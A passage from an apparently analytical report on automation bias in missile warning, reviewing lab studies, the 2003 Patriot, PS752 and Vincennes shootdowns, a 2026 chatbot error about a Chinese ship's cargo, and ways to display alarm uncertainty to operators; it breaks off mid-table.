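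*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance from the machine. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people overlook faults that an automated aid misses and whether they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students worked on a simple flight simulator. Some had gauges and an automated aid that alerted them to faults, and the others had only the gauges. The students with the aid knew that the gauges were always right. When the aid missed a fault, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted,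 they followed it about 65% of the time.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In a related simulator experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot who got the message shut the engine down, although they had said in interviews that such a message alone would not be enough reason to do so. Many later remembered another sign of fire that had not been there.

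An aid's good past performance can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy increases the risk of bias, citing a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. The review reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The inference is plausible, but the aids differed in how consistent they were as well as how accurate, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

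Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Their participants flew a simulator and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine for faults. They caught about 33% of the faults the software missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants who only monitored the engine caught nearly all of the missed faults. Inattention under workload therefore probably explains much of automation bias, since people with several tasks reasonably spend less time checking the one that a machine seems to be handling.

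### Ignoring a right one

In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton studied how people respond to unreliable alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so when 25% of the alarms were correct, they answered roughly 25% of them. Most of the other students answered either every alarm or none.

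Matching is a poor strategy. If someone answers a random quarter of the alarms, that person also misses three quarters of the real problems. By the cost rule for thresholds, an alarm that is right once in 1,000 times can still be worth checking, but an operator who matched would check only one such alarm in 1,000. (The experiment did not test alarms anywhere near that unreliable, so this is an extrapolation.)

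Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts of possible aircraft conflicts at American air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

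The controllers had their own radar picture, so they could judge a conflict without the alarm. An operator who sees only a processed alarm can't check it this way, and would have more reason to rely on the system's past record. This is a good argument for keeping raw sensor data available to warning crews.

### The mix of false alarms and misses

Operators show compliance when they act on a system's alarms, and reliance when they take its silence to mean there is no threat. Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction, expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

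Operators who no longer trust a system to flag every threat keep checking the raw data when there is no alarm. This takes attention away from other work, but it may catch threats that the system misses. Operators may also dismiss a real threat if they have stopped trusting the alarms.

Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the distinction in 2007 with 32 students, who tracked a moving target while automation monitored a set of gauges. Misses appeared to affect only reliance. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. A plausible reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately, because it interrupts them, but may never learn of a miss.

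Engineers who choose a threshold should therefore consider the operators as well as the sensor. In the bell-curve model with curves three standard deviations apart, a threshold of 1 detects 97.7% of missiles and a less sensitive threshold of 2 detects 84.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that operators act on 80% of alarms at the lower threshold, because so many are false, and on 95% at the higher one. The sensor and operators together would then catch slightly more missiles at the higher threshold, 80% compared with 78%.

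The most widely cited estimate of when people would do better without automation is a reliability below about 70%, from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) by Wickens and Dixon. They combined 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating the automation's reliability to the benefit people got from it. The benefit fell to zero at a reliability of 0.70 and was negative below that. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, which suggests that busy people relied on bad automation to protect their other tasks.

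The 70% figure is hard to apply to missile warning because it counts all correct outputs, including silence when nothing is wrong. At a base rate of one in a million, the imaginary sensor with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms is correct in 99.9% of cases, well above 70%, yet only one in 1,000 of its alarms is correct. The figure is also an average over different tasks, so the point where automation stops helping will vary.

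A long warning chain could produce both a cry-wolf effect and automation bias. The 2022 figures for the SBIRS satellites implied 1,200 false tracks for every real one near the start of the chain, a ratio that favours a cry-wolf effect. Crews and software then remove most of the false tracks, so a senior commander receives far fewer. This favours automation bias, particularly if the commander knows how rarely a report gets that far. These effects are inferred from the laboratory results, and nobody has published a test of the inference on a real warning chain.

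### Experiments with a military task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples were representative of all adults in seven countries and of urban adults in China and Russia. Respondents identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

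People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with shallow knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. An experimenter can't randomly assign people a background in AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern.

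Respondents' reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the aid as highly competent. Officers in a warning service may likewise rely more on software if they hear that it has passed extensive tests, even in conditions that the tests did not cover.

Changing a right answer to a wrong one because of an algorithm looks like automation bias, but it can be the result of a sensible policy. Suppose that a person working alone is right in 70% of cases, the aid is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases with two possible answers:

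| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person is right** | 63 | 7 |
| **The person is wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The person and the aid disagree in 34 cases, and the aid is right in 27 of those, or 79%. Someone who knows nothing else about the case should therefore always switch to the aid's answer, even though this means giving up a correct answer seven times. Automation bias means relying on the aid more than its accuracy justifies. If the aid's accuracy fell to 60% in a new environment and the person still switched every time, they would score 60% instead of 70%.

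Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They thought the cadets might rely too much on AI because future officers expect to make fast decisions without much technical knowledge, or might be more careful because of their training. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. Compared with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education, the cadets were less prone to distorted judgments about the advice.

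This undercuts an assumption of the earlier study, which surveyed the public on the grounds that military personnel would probably not perform the task differently. But the reason for the difference is uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn had published results from the public by June 2023, nearly two years before the cadets took the survey. Many people gained experience with chatbots in between, and the earlier study linked experience to better judgment. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference.

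The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The results are encouraging about how future officers approach advice from an algorithm, but they are weak evidence of how a tired crew would treat an alarm at night.

### From the laboratory to the watch floor

In nearly all of these experiments, real threats were common enough for participants to encounter several within an hour, whereas missile warning crews watch for an attack that has never come. People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, participants searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task that resembles baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An attack is far rarer than one in 100, although a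 large attack would also be much more conspicuous than a tool in a cluttered picture.

Laboratory participants and warning crews also differ in the feedback they get. A participant can learn how often an aid is right. Crews get such feedback on regional launches, which happen often, but every live alarm they know of that signaled a nuclear attack on their own country has been false. An officer who learned only from that record might conclude that such alarms are always false, but the record is too short to show this.

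If the correct response to every simulated attack in an exercise is to report it, the crew practises recognising attacks but not errors. A training programme could avoid this by including faulty data, sensors that disagree and harmless launches.

Warning officers also work in teams, whereas most experimental participants work alone. A second person does not necessarily help. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested two-person crews on a simulator, the crews made about as many automation bias errors as individuals did. But both crew members used the same automated aid, and officers at separate command posts with separate data can catch errors that people sharing a display would all miss.

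The historical record is somewhat reassuring. The officers who faced the false alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 did not behave like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine, but each time they had clear reasons to doubt the alarm.

Horowitz and colleagues worried in 2019 that automation could make early warning more opaque to its users, who might trust it over their own judgment in a crisis. Automation can also leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, used 20 people to do work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Targeting is a different job from missile warning, but a similar cut in a warning crew would remove many independent observers.

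The experiments are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake crews may make than to how often they would make them. People probably check a reliable system less when they are busy, and respond less to alarms that are usually false. But percentages from students on a simulator do not give the probability that a NORAD officer would believe a false attack. Conventional air defence offers closer evidence, because crews there have had to decide within minutes whether to fire.

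### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered the many types in use around the world instead of those Iraq might have. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no valid reply. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the unencrypted modes, and the board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power.

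The crew had about a minute to decide. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had limited information about what else was in the air. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on recognising threats and included little on identifying false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

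The software made the wrong classification before the crew did anything. The crew then did not correct it, partly because the battery had little independent evidence that it was wrong. This was an error of commission, but it would be unfair to blame only the crew's psychology, since they did much of what the army had trained them to do.

On 2 April, a Patriot system mistook an American F/A-18 near Karbala for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes that officers had ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched. In his account, the crew's mistake was losing track of what the system would do next, more than accepting a wrong recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn similarly attribute the two accidents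 to both human and machine failures, made worse by an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings.

The base rate made such accidents likely, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two aircraft wrongly destroyed amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, which would look like a very low error rate in a test, but they were almost one in five of the eleven targets when counted with the nine missiles. The board noted that because many batteries had observed many of these flights, even a very improbable failure could occur. It recommended giving operators more control over the battery.

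### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on alert for retaliation.

According to the final report that Iran's civil aviation authority published in March 2021, the crew of a mobile launcher had moved it and failed to realign its radar with north, so the displayed directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from a direction where no departing airliner should have been. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the required permission.

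The failure began before anyone had to classify the target. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the misalignment gave it a false direction, so a person who trusted the display could reach a reasonable conclusion from wrong data. This resembles automation bias because the operator relied on an instrument without checking it. Checking the display against a known landmark or a routine flight from the airport could have exposed an error that large. A perfectly calibrated classifier would not have helped if it had used the same wrong direction as evidence.

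The requirement to get permission before firing should have contained the error. Military controllers had cleared the flight for departure, so another part of the same defence network had information that could have saved it. When communications failed, the operator treated the lack of an answer as a reason to fire. The safer rule would be to hold fire when nobody can confirm the target, although a unit under attack might then lose the chance to defend itself.

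This account relies heavily on what the Iranian military told the civilian investigators. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in June 2021 that the shooting was not premeditated, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible and criticised them for leaving the airspace open. Canadian officials also complained that Iran had not properly explained why it happened. The misaligned radar may explain the wrong direction, but it doesn't explain why a crew could make that mistake and then fire alone.

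### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser's crew fired two missiles at the airliner, believing it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

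Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation and compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. In the final minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recordings showed that it had climbed continuously since take-off and was at about 12,000 feet. It was also transmitting a civilian identification code.

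The mistake seems to have begun when an operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, which the airliner had not transmitted. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft. After that report, people interpreted new information to fit an attack. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment" and attributed it to stress and an unconscious distortion of the data.

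Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Fogarty's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis had the correct altitude and the civilian code, but people made the identification. The crew misread or misreported the numbers, which is different from overruling an identification made by the machine.

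The operators therefore misinterpreted correct sensor data. More trust in the machine would have helped only if it had led someone to recheck the altitude. The display layout made the climb harder to notice because operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The case shows that a human check does not always make a system safer.

### A Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in their CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The error came from a language model's reading of documents, whereas the Patriot, PS752 and Vincennes cases involved a sensor tracking a possible threat.

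*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts an incident that four unnamed sources described to CNN. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

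CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that neither the ship's name nor the exact date is public. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times.

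Many outlets repeated the story, but they all depend on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm it. They also differ on who brought the source material together, which affects where the error arose. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* has the analyst giving the chatbot both classified intercepts and public information. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* has the chatbot combining the two. If the analyst chose the documents, the chatbot misread them, but if the chatbot found some of them itself, it could also have connected unrelated records. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as made up, which is a stronger claim than saying that the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

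The critical failure was that the analyst circulated the chatbot's answer without adequately checking it against the manifest and the intercepts. The report's format then made the error harder to catch. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. A reader who saw a chatbot's answer on a screen might have asked for the evidence, but in a formal report the same answer looked as if an analyst had already examined the evidence. Officials finally discovered the error by going back to the original intelligence.

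One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would very probably have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, but it is unclear whether China would have responded with force. The aircraft were able to turn back.

CNN's sources also described conditions that would encourage automation bias. According to Outlook India, several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. The concern about younger analysts seems to conflict with the West Point results, in which cadets handled advice from an algorithm relatively well. Both could be true, since the cadets were taking a short survey and had no supervisor waiting for a report.

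Different parts of the government use different tools, and officials told CNN that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output. One source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. No error rate can be calculated from these accounts because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports analysts circulate or how many are checked against the original evidence.

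## How to show uncertainty to operators

The false report about the Chinese ship was hard to catch because its format hid how weak the evidence was. A warning display can also hide weak evidence if it reduces a doubtful detection to the single word "missile". An operator needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right, what evidence supports it, what evidence is missing, and whether engineers have tested the software on similar signals.

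The display has to state which event a probability refers to, because an 8% chance of a missile launch and an 8% chance of an attack on North America call for very different responses.

The sonar aid Horizon is a useful model for showing the supporting evidence. Mansell describes a Horizon window that shows, for each possible identity of a vessel, how much of the evidence supports that identity, how much contradicts it and how much does neither. An operator can therefore distinguish a vessel with conflicting evidence from one with hardly any evidence, even when a single score would be the same for both.

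Strategic Command's colour ratings are one way to report gaps in sensor coverage. According to the extracts in Hayes, a regional warning unit rates itself by the worst of its sensors, processors and communications, which makes sense because a working satellite is no help if its data cannot reach anyone. But the ratings describe a whole area, and an operator judging a particular alarm needs to know whether the radar could have detected that object by now.

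The display should have a separate line showing when a signal is unfamiliar, because a classifier can give a high score to a signal unlike any in its training data. The line should give a reason, such as "no recorded launches from this area", so that operators do not take "unfamiliar" to mean "harmless".

### One alert in three formats

Suppose a satellite detects a hot, moving point that is still below the radar's horizon, and a classifier trained on balanced data gives "missile" a score of 0.99. If there are 1,200 false tracks for every missile, the probability of a launch, corrected for that ratio, is 7.6%.

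| Format | Text on the display |
|---|---|
| Graded alarm | AMBER: possible missile launch |
| Natural frequency | Possible missile launch. Of every 1,000 alerts like this one, about 76 come from launches. |
| Evidence panel | Missile launch: 8% (range 3% to 20%). **Supporting:** infrared brightness and motion. **Missing:** radar, which cannot see the object for another 3 minutes. **If radar then detects it:** 99%. **If radar does not:** below 0.1%. **Familiarity:** similar to recorded launches. |

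The range is based on an assumed 400 to 3,600 false tracks per missile. The two radar figures are based on an assumed independent sensor with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate.

A fourth display could use the same data but print the classifier's raw score, "Missile, 99%", which would badly mislead the operator. Correcting the score therefore matters more than choosing among the three formats.

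The panel takes the longest to read, but it is the only format that shows an officer that three more minutes will remove nearly all the uncertainty. An officer with one minute to act can't use that information and may read only the first line, so the panel should start with the probability.

### Graded alarms

A likelihood alarm display has several levels of alarm, depending on how probable the threat is. The imaginary sensor from the discussion of base rates, which examined a billion cases including 1,000 missiles, illustrates how much information a second level can add. Readings at or above the centre of the missile curve would trigger a red alarm, and the remaining alarms would be amber.

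| Level | Alarms | Missiles among them | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | about 1,001,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Red | about 530 | 500 | 94% |
| Amber | about 1,000,000 | 490 | 0.05% |

The sensor is the same, and it misses no more missiles than before. Operators now have a small group of alarms that deserve immediate attention, although the 94% depends on assumptions about very rare clutter. The amber group still contains half of the missiles, so a crew that learned to ignore amber alarms would miss them.

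Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz introduced the idea of grading alarms by likelihood in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or from noise. A simulated monitoring system warned them with graded colours or graded spoken phrases. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

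Later results are mixed. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of nearby aircraft. Three levels of alert worked no better than two. In a 2014 study by Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey, people with graded alarms did better on both the alarm task and a second task than people with a plain alarm. When participants could also check the raw data, they judged alarms more accurately under both systems, but with the plain alarm, checking hurt their performance on the second task. The grades probably helped people decide which alarms were worth checking.

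Raw data has already proved useful in missile warning. In June 1980, the boards that displayed the false missile counts also showed indications from the sensors, according to the Department of Defense memo to President Carter. These were blank, so duty officers knew from the beginning, without interpreting an infrared signal, that the alarm was probably false. A simple line such as "satellites: no launch detected" can give a busy officer much of the benefit of raw data without the need to analyse it.

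### Words, frequencies and ranges

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) sets a standard verbal scale for US intelligence agencies. For example, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. On this scale, the alert in the example is "very unlikely" to be a launch. That is accurate, but a tired operator could easily take it as permission to ignore the alert.

The scale's lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so the scale has no term for the much smaller probabilities of rare catastrophes. An alarm could raise the probability of an attack from one in a million to one in 1,000 without changing the wording.

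People also interpret the words differently. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside them. A link to the full table or a pop-up note did not help nearly as much. A warning service that uses words should therefore print the numbers next to them.

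Natural frequencies, such as "of 1,000 such alerts, 2 were launches", help people apply Bayes' rule. A 2017 review of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24% of people solved Bayes' rule problems when the information came as natural frequencies, compared with 4% when it came as probabilities. But those people had to calculate the answer themselves from the base rate and the error rates. The format should help operators much less when the display already gives the result, since "2 in 1,000" and "0.2%" are the same answer.

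A frequency still has one advantage over a percentage because it specifies the group of cases behind the number. This can prompt an operator to check whether the current alert belongs in that group. But frequencies can mislead operators about nuclear attacks, because no past alert has come from one. Even if "0 of 4,000 such alerts were attacks" is true, it does not show that the next alert is false.

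Ranges are useful mainly when the operator has time to collect more evidence. Suppose two alerts both have an average probability of 8%, one with a range of 7% to 9% and the other with a range of 3% to 20%. If the operator has to act now, the expected losses are the same for both, so the best action is too. If there is time to collect more evidence, the wider range matters because that evidence is likely to be more useful for the second alert.

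A "fan" on a map, such as the one Odom described in March 1980, can show where a missile might land without showing how probable each place is. Shading the more probable areas would help officers tell a fan that barely touches Oregon from one centred on it.

### Trials with AI predictions

Researchers have studied how to calculate uncertainty much more than how people use it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that machine learning research has largely treated AI systems in isolation. The trials that do include people mostly test members of the public on everyday tasks.

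*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), which came partly from the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a study of 445 people. Participants read a short description of a person and made a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a student would pass a course. One group had no help, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with its uncertainty.

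Showing the prediction alone greatly improved accuracy, by about 1.2 standard deviations judging from the published statistics. One standard deviation here is the typical spread between participants in the same group. Showing the prediction's uncertainty as well improved accuracy by about another 0.3 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). It also made people's confidence match their accuracy better, and it did not slow them down.

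In a second experiment, 600 people saw uncertainty as either a single value or a distribution, on either a needle gauge or a dot plot. Distributions did not help more than single values, and the dots did not show distributions better than the needle, though the researchers had expected both. Speed did not differ either. Every group saw uncertainty in some form, so this experiment did not retest whether showing it helps at all.

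The first experiment's small gain may also be larger than warning crews would see in practice. Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to check that their uncertainty estimates were good before showing them to anyone, which a warning service cannot do for a live alarm. The experiment's two possible answers were equally common, whereas missile warning crews look for something extremely rare.

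Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that, in a similar income-prediction task, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. They suggested that people may need knowledge the AI lacks to correct its errors. The Army-funded trial is consistent with this, because people and the AI had the same information and only seven of the 148 participants given uncertainty information beat the AI's accuracy. Missile warning officers often do have additional information, such as a launch notice or a call from another command post, so a well-placed warning of doubt could help them more.

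*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al.) compared prediction sets, which include more possible answers when the model is less certain, with fixed lists of three answers. In the main experiment, 450 people classified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. The sets and the fixed lists contained the right answer about equally often. The table gives the gains in accuracy in standard deviations.

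| Task | Fixed list compared with no help | Variable set compared with no help | Variable set compared with fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Statisticians usually call effects of 0.4 to 0.7 medium-sized. In the emotions task, accuracy rose from 55.4% with the fixed list to 59.1%. People benefited most when the set contained only one answer, so much of the gain came from cases where the model was sure.

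The prediction sets made people clearly faster only in the names task. In the emotions task, people with no help were fastest, though that difference could be chance. People with the sets also tended to do worse than unaided people on the kinds of object that the model recognised badly. In two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than the people using the sets.

Prediction sets did less well in a different trial by Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues (2024), in which people labelled images using either prediction sets or the model's top one or top several answers. For easy images, prediction sets were no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, particularly when the sets were small. This is encouraging for unfamiliar threats, but a set is likely to be small only if the model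 can still narrow down the answer.

A more basic limitation of sets for warning is that they do not show how likely each member is. Suppose one signal has probabilities of 74% for missile, 16% for aircraft and 10% for sun glint, and another has 16%, 74% and 10%. With a cut-off of 15%, both give the set "missile or aircraft", although the first is far more likely to need a response. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best use of a set is "underdefined", because the set alone does not determine what a decision-maker should do. A warning display that uses sets should therefore also give the probability of each member.

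In the trial closest to a military setting, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 simulated approaches each while a neural network advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group stalled significantly less often and was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. A missile warning officer may not get the quick feedback that a pilot gets from an aircraft in ice, but the result is good evidence that trained people can use changing confidence information while they are busy.

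### NORAD's system confidence

NORAD set a precedent for graded displays during the Cold War by stating its confidence in the warning system separately from its threat assessment. Individual operators also gave their own ratings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), the Pave Paws radars supplied the type of object, its launch time and its predicted place and time of impact, and the radar's operator added "his or her confidence in the validity of the report".

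On 6 June 1980, the Pentagon convened a conference two minutes after the false missile counts reappeared, and NORAD immediately reported "no confidence" in the displays. That rating prevented any further alert measures, but bomber crews had already received the order to start their engines.

Under the new rule, Strategic Air Command (SAC) would ready its forces only after receiving a sufficient grade of NORAD "System Confidence" or data directly from the sensors, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, the NORAD talking paper of July 1980. The grade names are garbled in the text of the declassified scan. "Medium or high" is the most plausible reading, but no clearer copy or second document confirms it. Hart and Goldwater did not mention confidence grades, but they support the part about direct data. They wrote that, under most conditions, the SAC duty officer now had to compare the sensors'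 direct data with NORAD's instead of alerting the bombers on any indication of attack.

Neither condition would have been met in June, because no sensor had detected anything and NORAD had no confidence in the displays. The new rule would probably have kept the crews in their quarters. Because direct data was enough on its own, SAC could also act on a satellite or Pave Paws report in a real attack without waiting for NORAD's grade.

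But the rule would not have stopped every false alarm, since NORAD had also reported high confidence during the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979.

The word "confidence" could mean that the equipment worked, that a report was valid or, in the procedure Marsh described in 1985, that more than one kind of sensor had confirmed the warning. A listener could easily take any of these to mean that an attack was probable. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to state their confidence and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, to prevent a similar confusion. A warning display could follow this rule by using separate lines, for example "equipment: normal", "launch: 8%" and "attack on North America: no assessment yet".

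NORAD's confidence grades show that officers could add a short statement of how confident they were to a warning within minutes, and that a command could make its response depend on that statement. The public record doesn't show how often each grade proved right, so outsiders can't tell whether "high" deserved more trust than "medium".

### The dispute over showing a number

Critics of numerical displays worry about false precision. The base rate of a nuclear attack is unknown, the classifier may be poorly calibrated, and a figure such as 7.6% looks like a measurement. A person who sees the figure may also stop thinking independently. In a 2025 experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and the effect could last after the AI stopped helping. An overconfident classifier could therefore make its operators overconfident.

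Mansell said that in his experience, uniformed personnel tend to overestimate numerical measures of belief. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) similarly found in survey experiments that national security professionals became more overconfident when they put their own estimates into numbers. But when they received numerical estimates from others, they were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. This is evidence against the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless, at least when they can read a survey at their own pace.

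More caution could be a problem if it leads to paralysis. The Army-funded trial and the prediction-set trial found little sign that showing uncertainty slows people down, but their participants had no deadline. The icing trial put pilots under pressure, and confidence information helped them. The limited evidence so far suggests that paralysis is unlikely, but none of it comes from people who had two minutes to judge a possible nuclear attack.

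The best argument for showing the number is that hiding it does not remove the judgment. It leaves the judgment to whoever set the alarm threshold. In terms of P, the probability of a threat given the alarm, the cost rule for thresholds is to act when

P > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If taking shelter does a thousandth as much harm as being caught in the open, soldiers should shelter when the probability of a threat exceeds about 0.1%. For a response that would do as much harm in error as a missed threat, the threshold is 50%. An alert with an 8% probability should therefore send the soldiers to shelter but not trigger the more drastic response. A plain alarm with one threshold cannot serve both users. If the threshold is low enough to warn the soldiers, the alarm will also sound for the officer considering the drastic response, and raising it to suit the officer would leave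 the soldiers in the open.

Operators should see where the current alert falls, even if designers are better placed to choose the thresholds. Designers can choose calmly, with data and time to think, while an operator chooses under stress and the next shift may choose differently. This is a good reason to agree on the limits in advance and mark them on the display.

False precision is easier to avoid than critics suggest, because the display can round to what the inputs support, such as "roughly 1 in 10" instead of 7.6%. For a possible nuclear attack, where most of the doubt concerns the base rate, it can show the result for more than one assumed base rate. The alarm from the imaginary sensor would read "0.1% if the chance of an attack beforehand was one in a million, 50% if it was one in 1,000". Two figures are less convenient than one, but they show that the answer also depends on a judgment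 about the political situation, which the commander is better placed to make than the software.

The amount of detail shown about uncertainty should depend on how many choices the recipient has. A soldier who can only take cover needs a plain alarm with a well-chosen threshold. An officer who can wait, call another command post or ready forces needs the probability and the state of the evidence. The alert software that the Pentagon sought in September 2026 is meant to serve both frontline operators and other machines, according to Military Times. Those machines can use the unrounded probability, but they will not detect that a number looks wrong, so the alert software must send them warnings about missing sensors and unfamiliar signals in a form they can act on.

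## Procedures and rules that allow for error

An officer who knows that an alert has an 8% chance of being right also needs to know which actions are allowed at that probability. Good procedures specify this in advance. An action should require stronger evidence the more harm it would do if the alarm were false and the harder it is to reverse.

### Matching the evidence to the action

The cost rule gives a separate threshold for each action. The second column below uses invented ratios to compare the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm of failing to act on a real one.

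| Action | Harm ratio | Probability of attack needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
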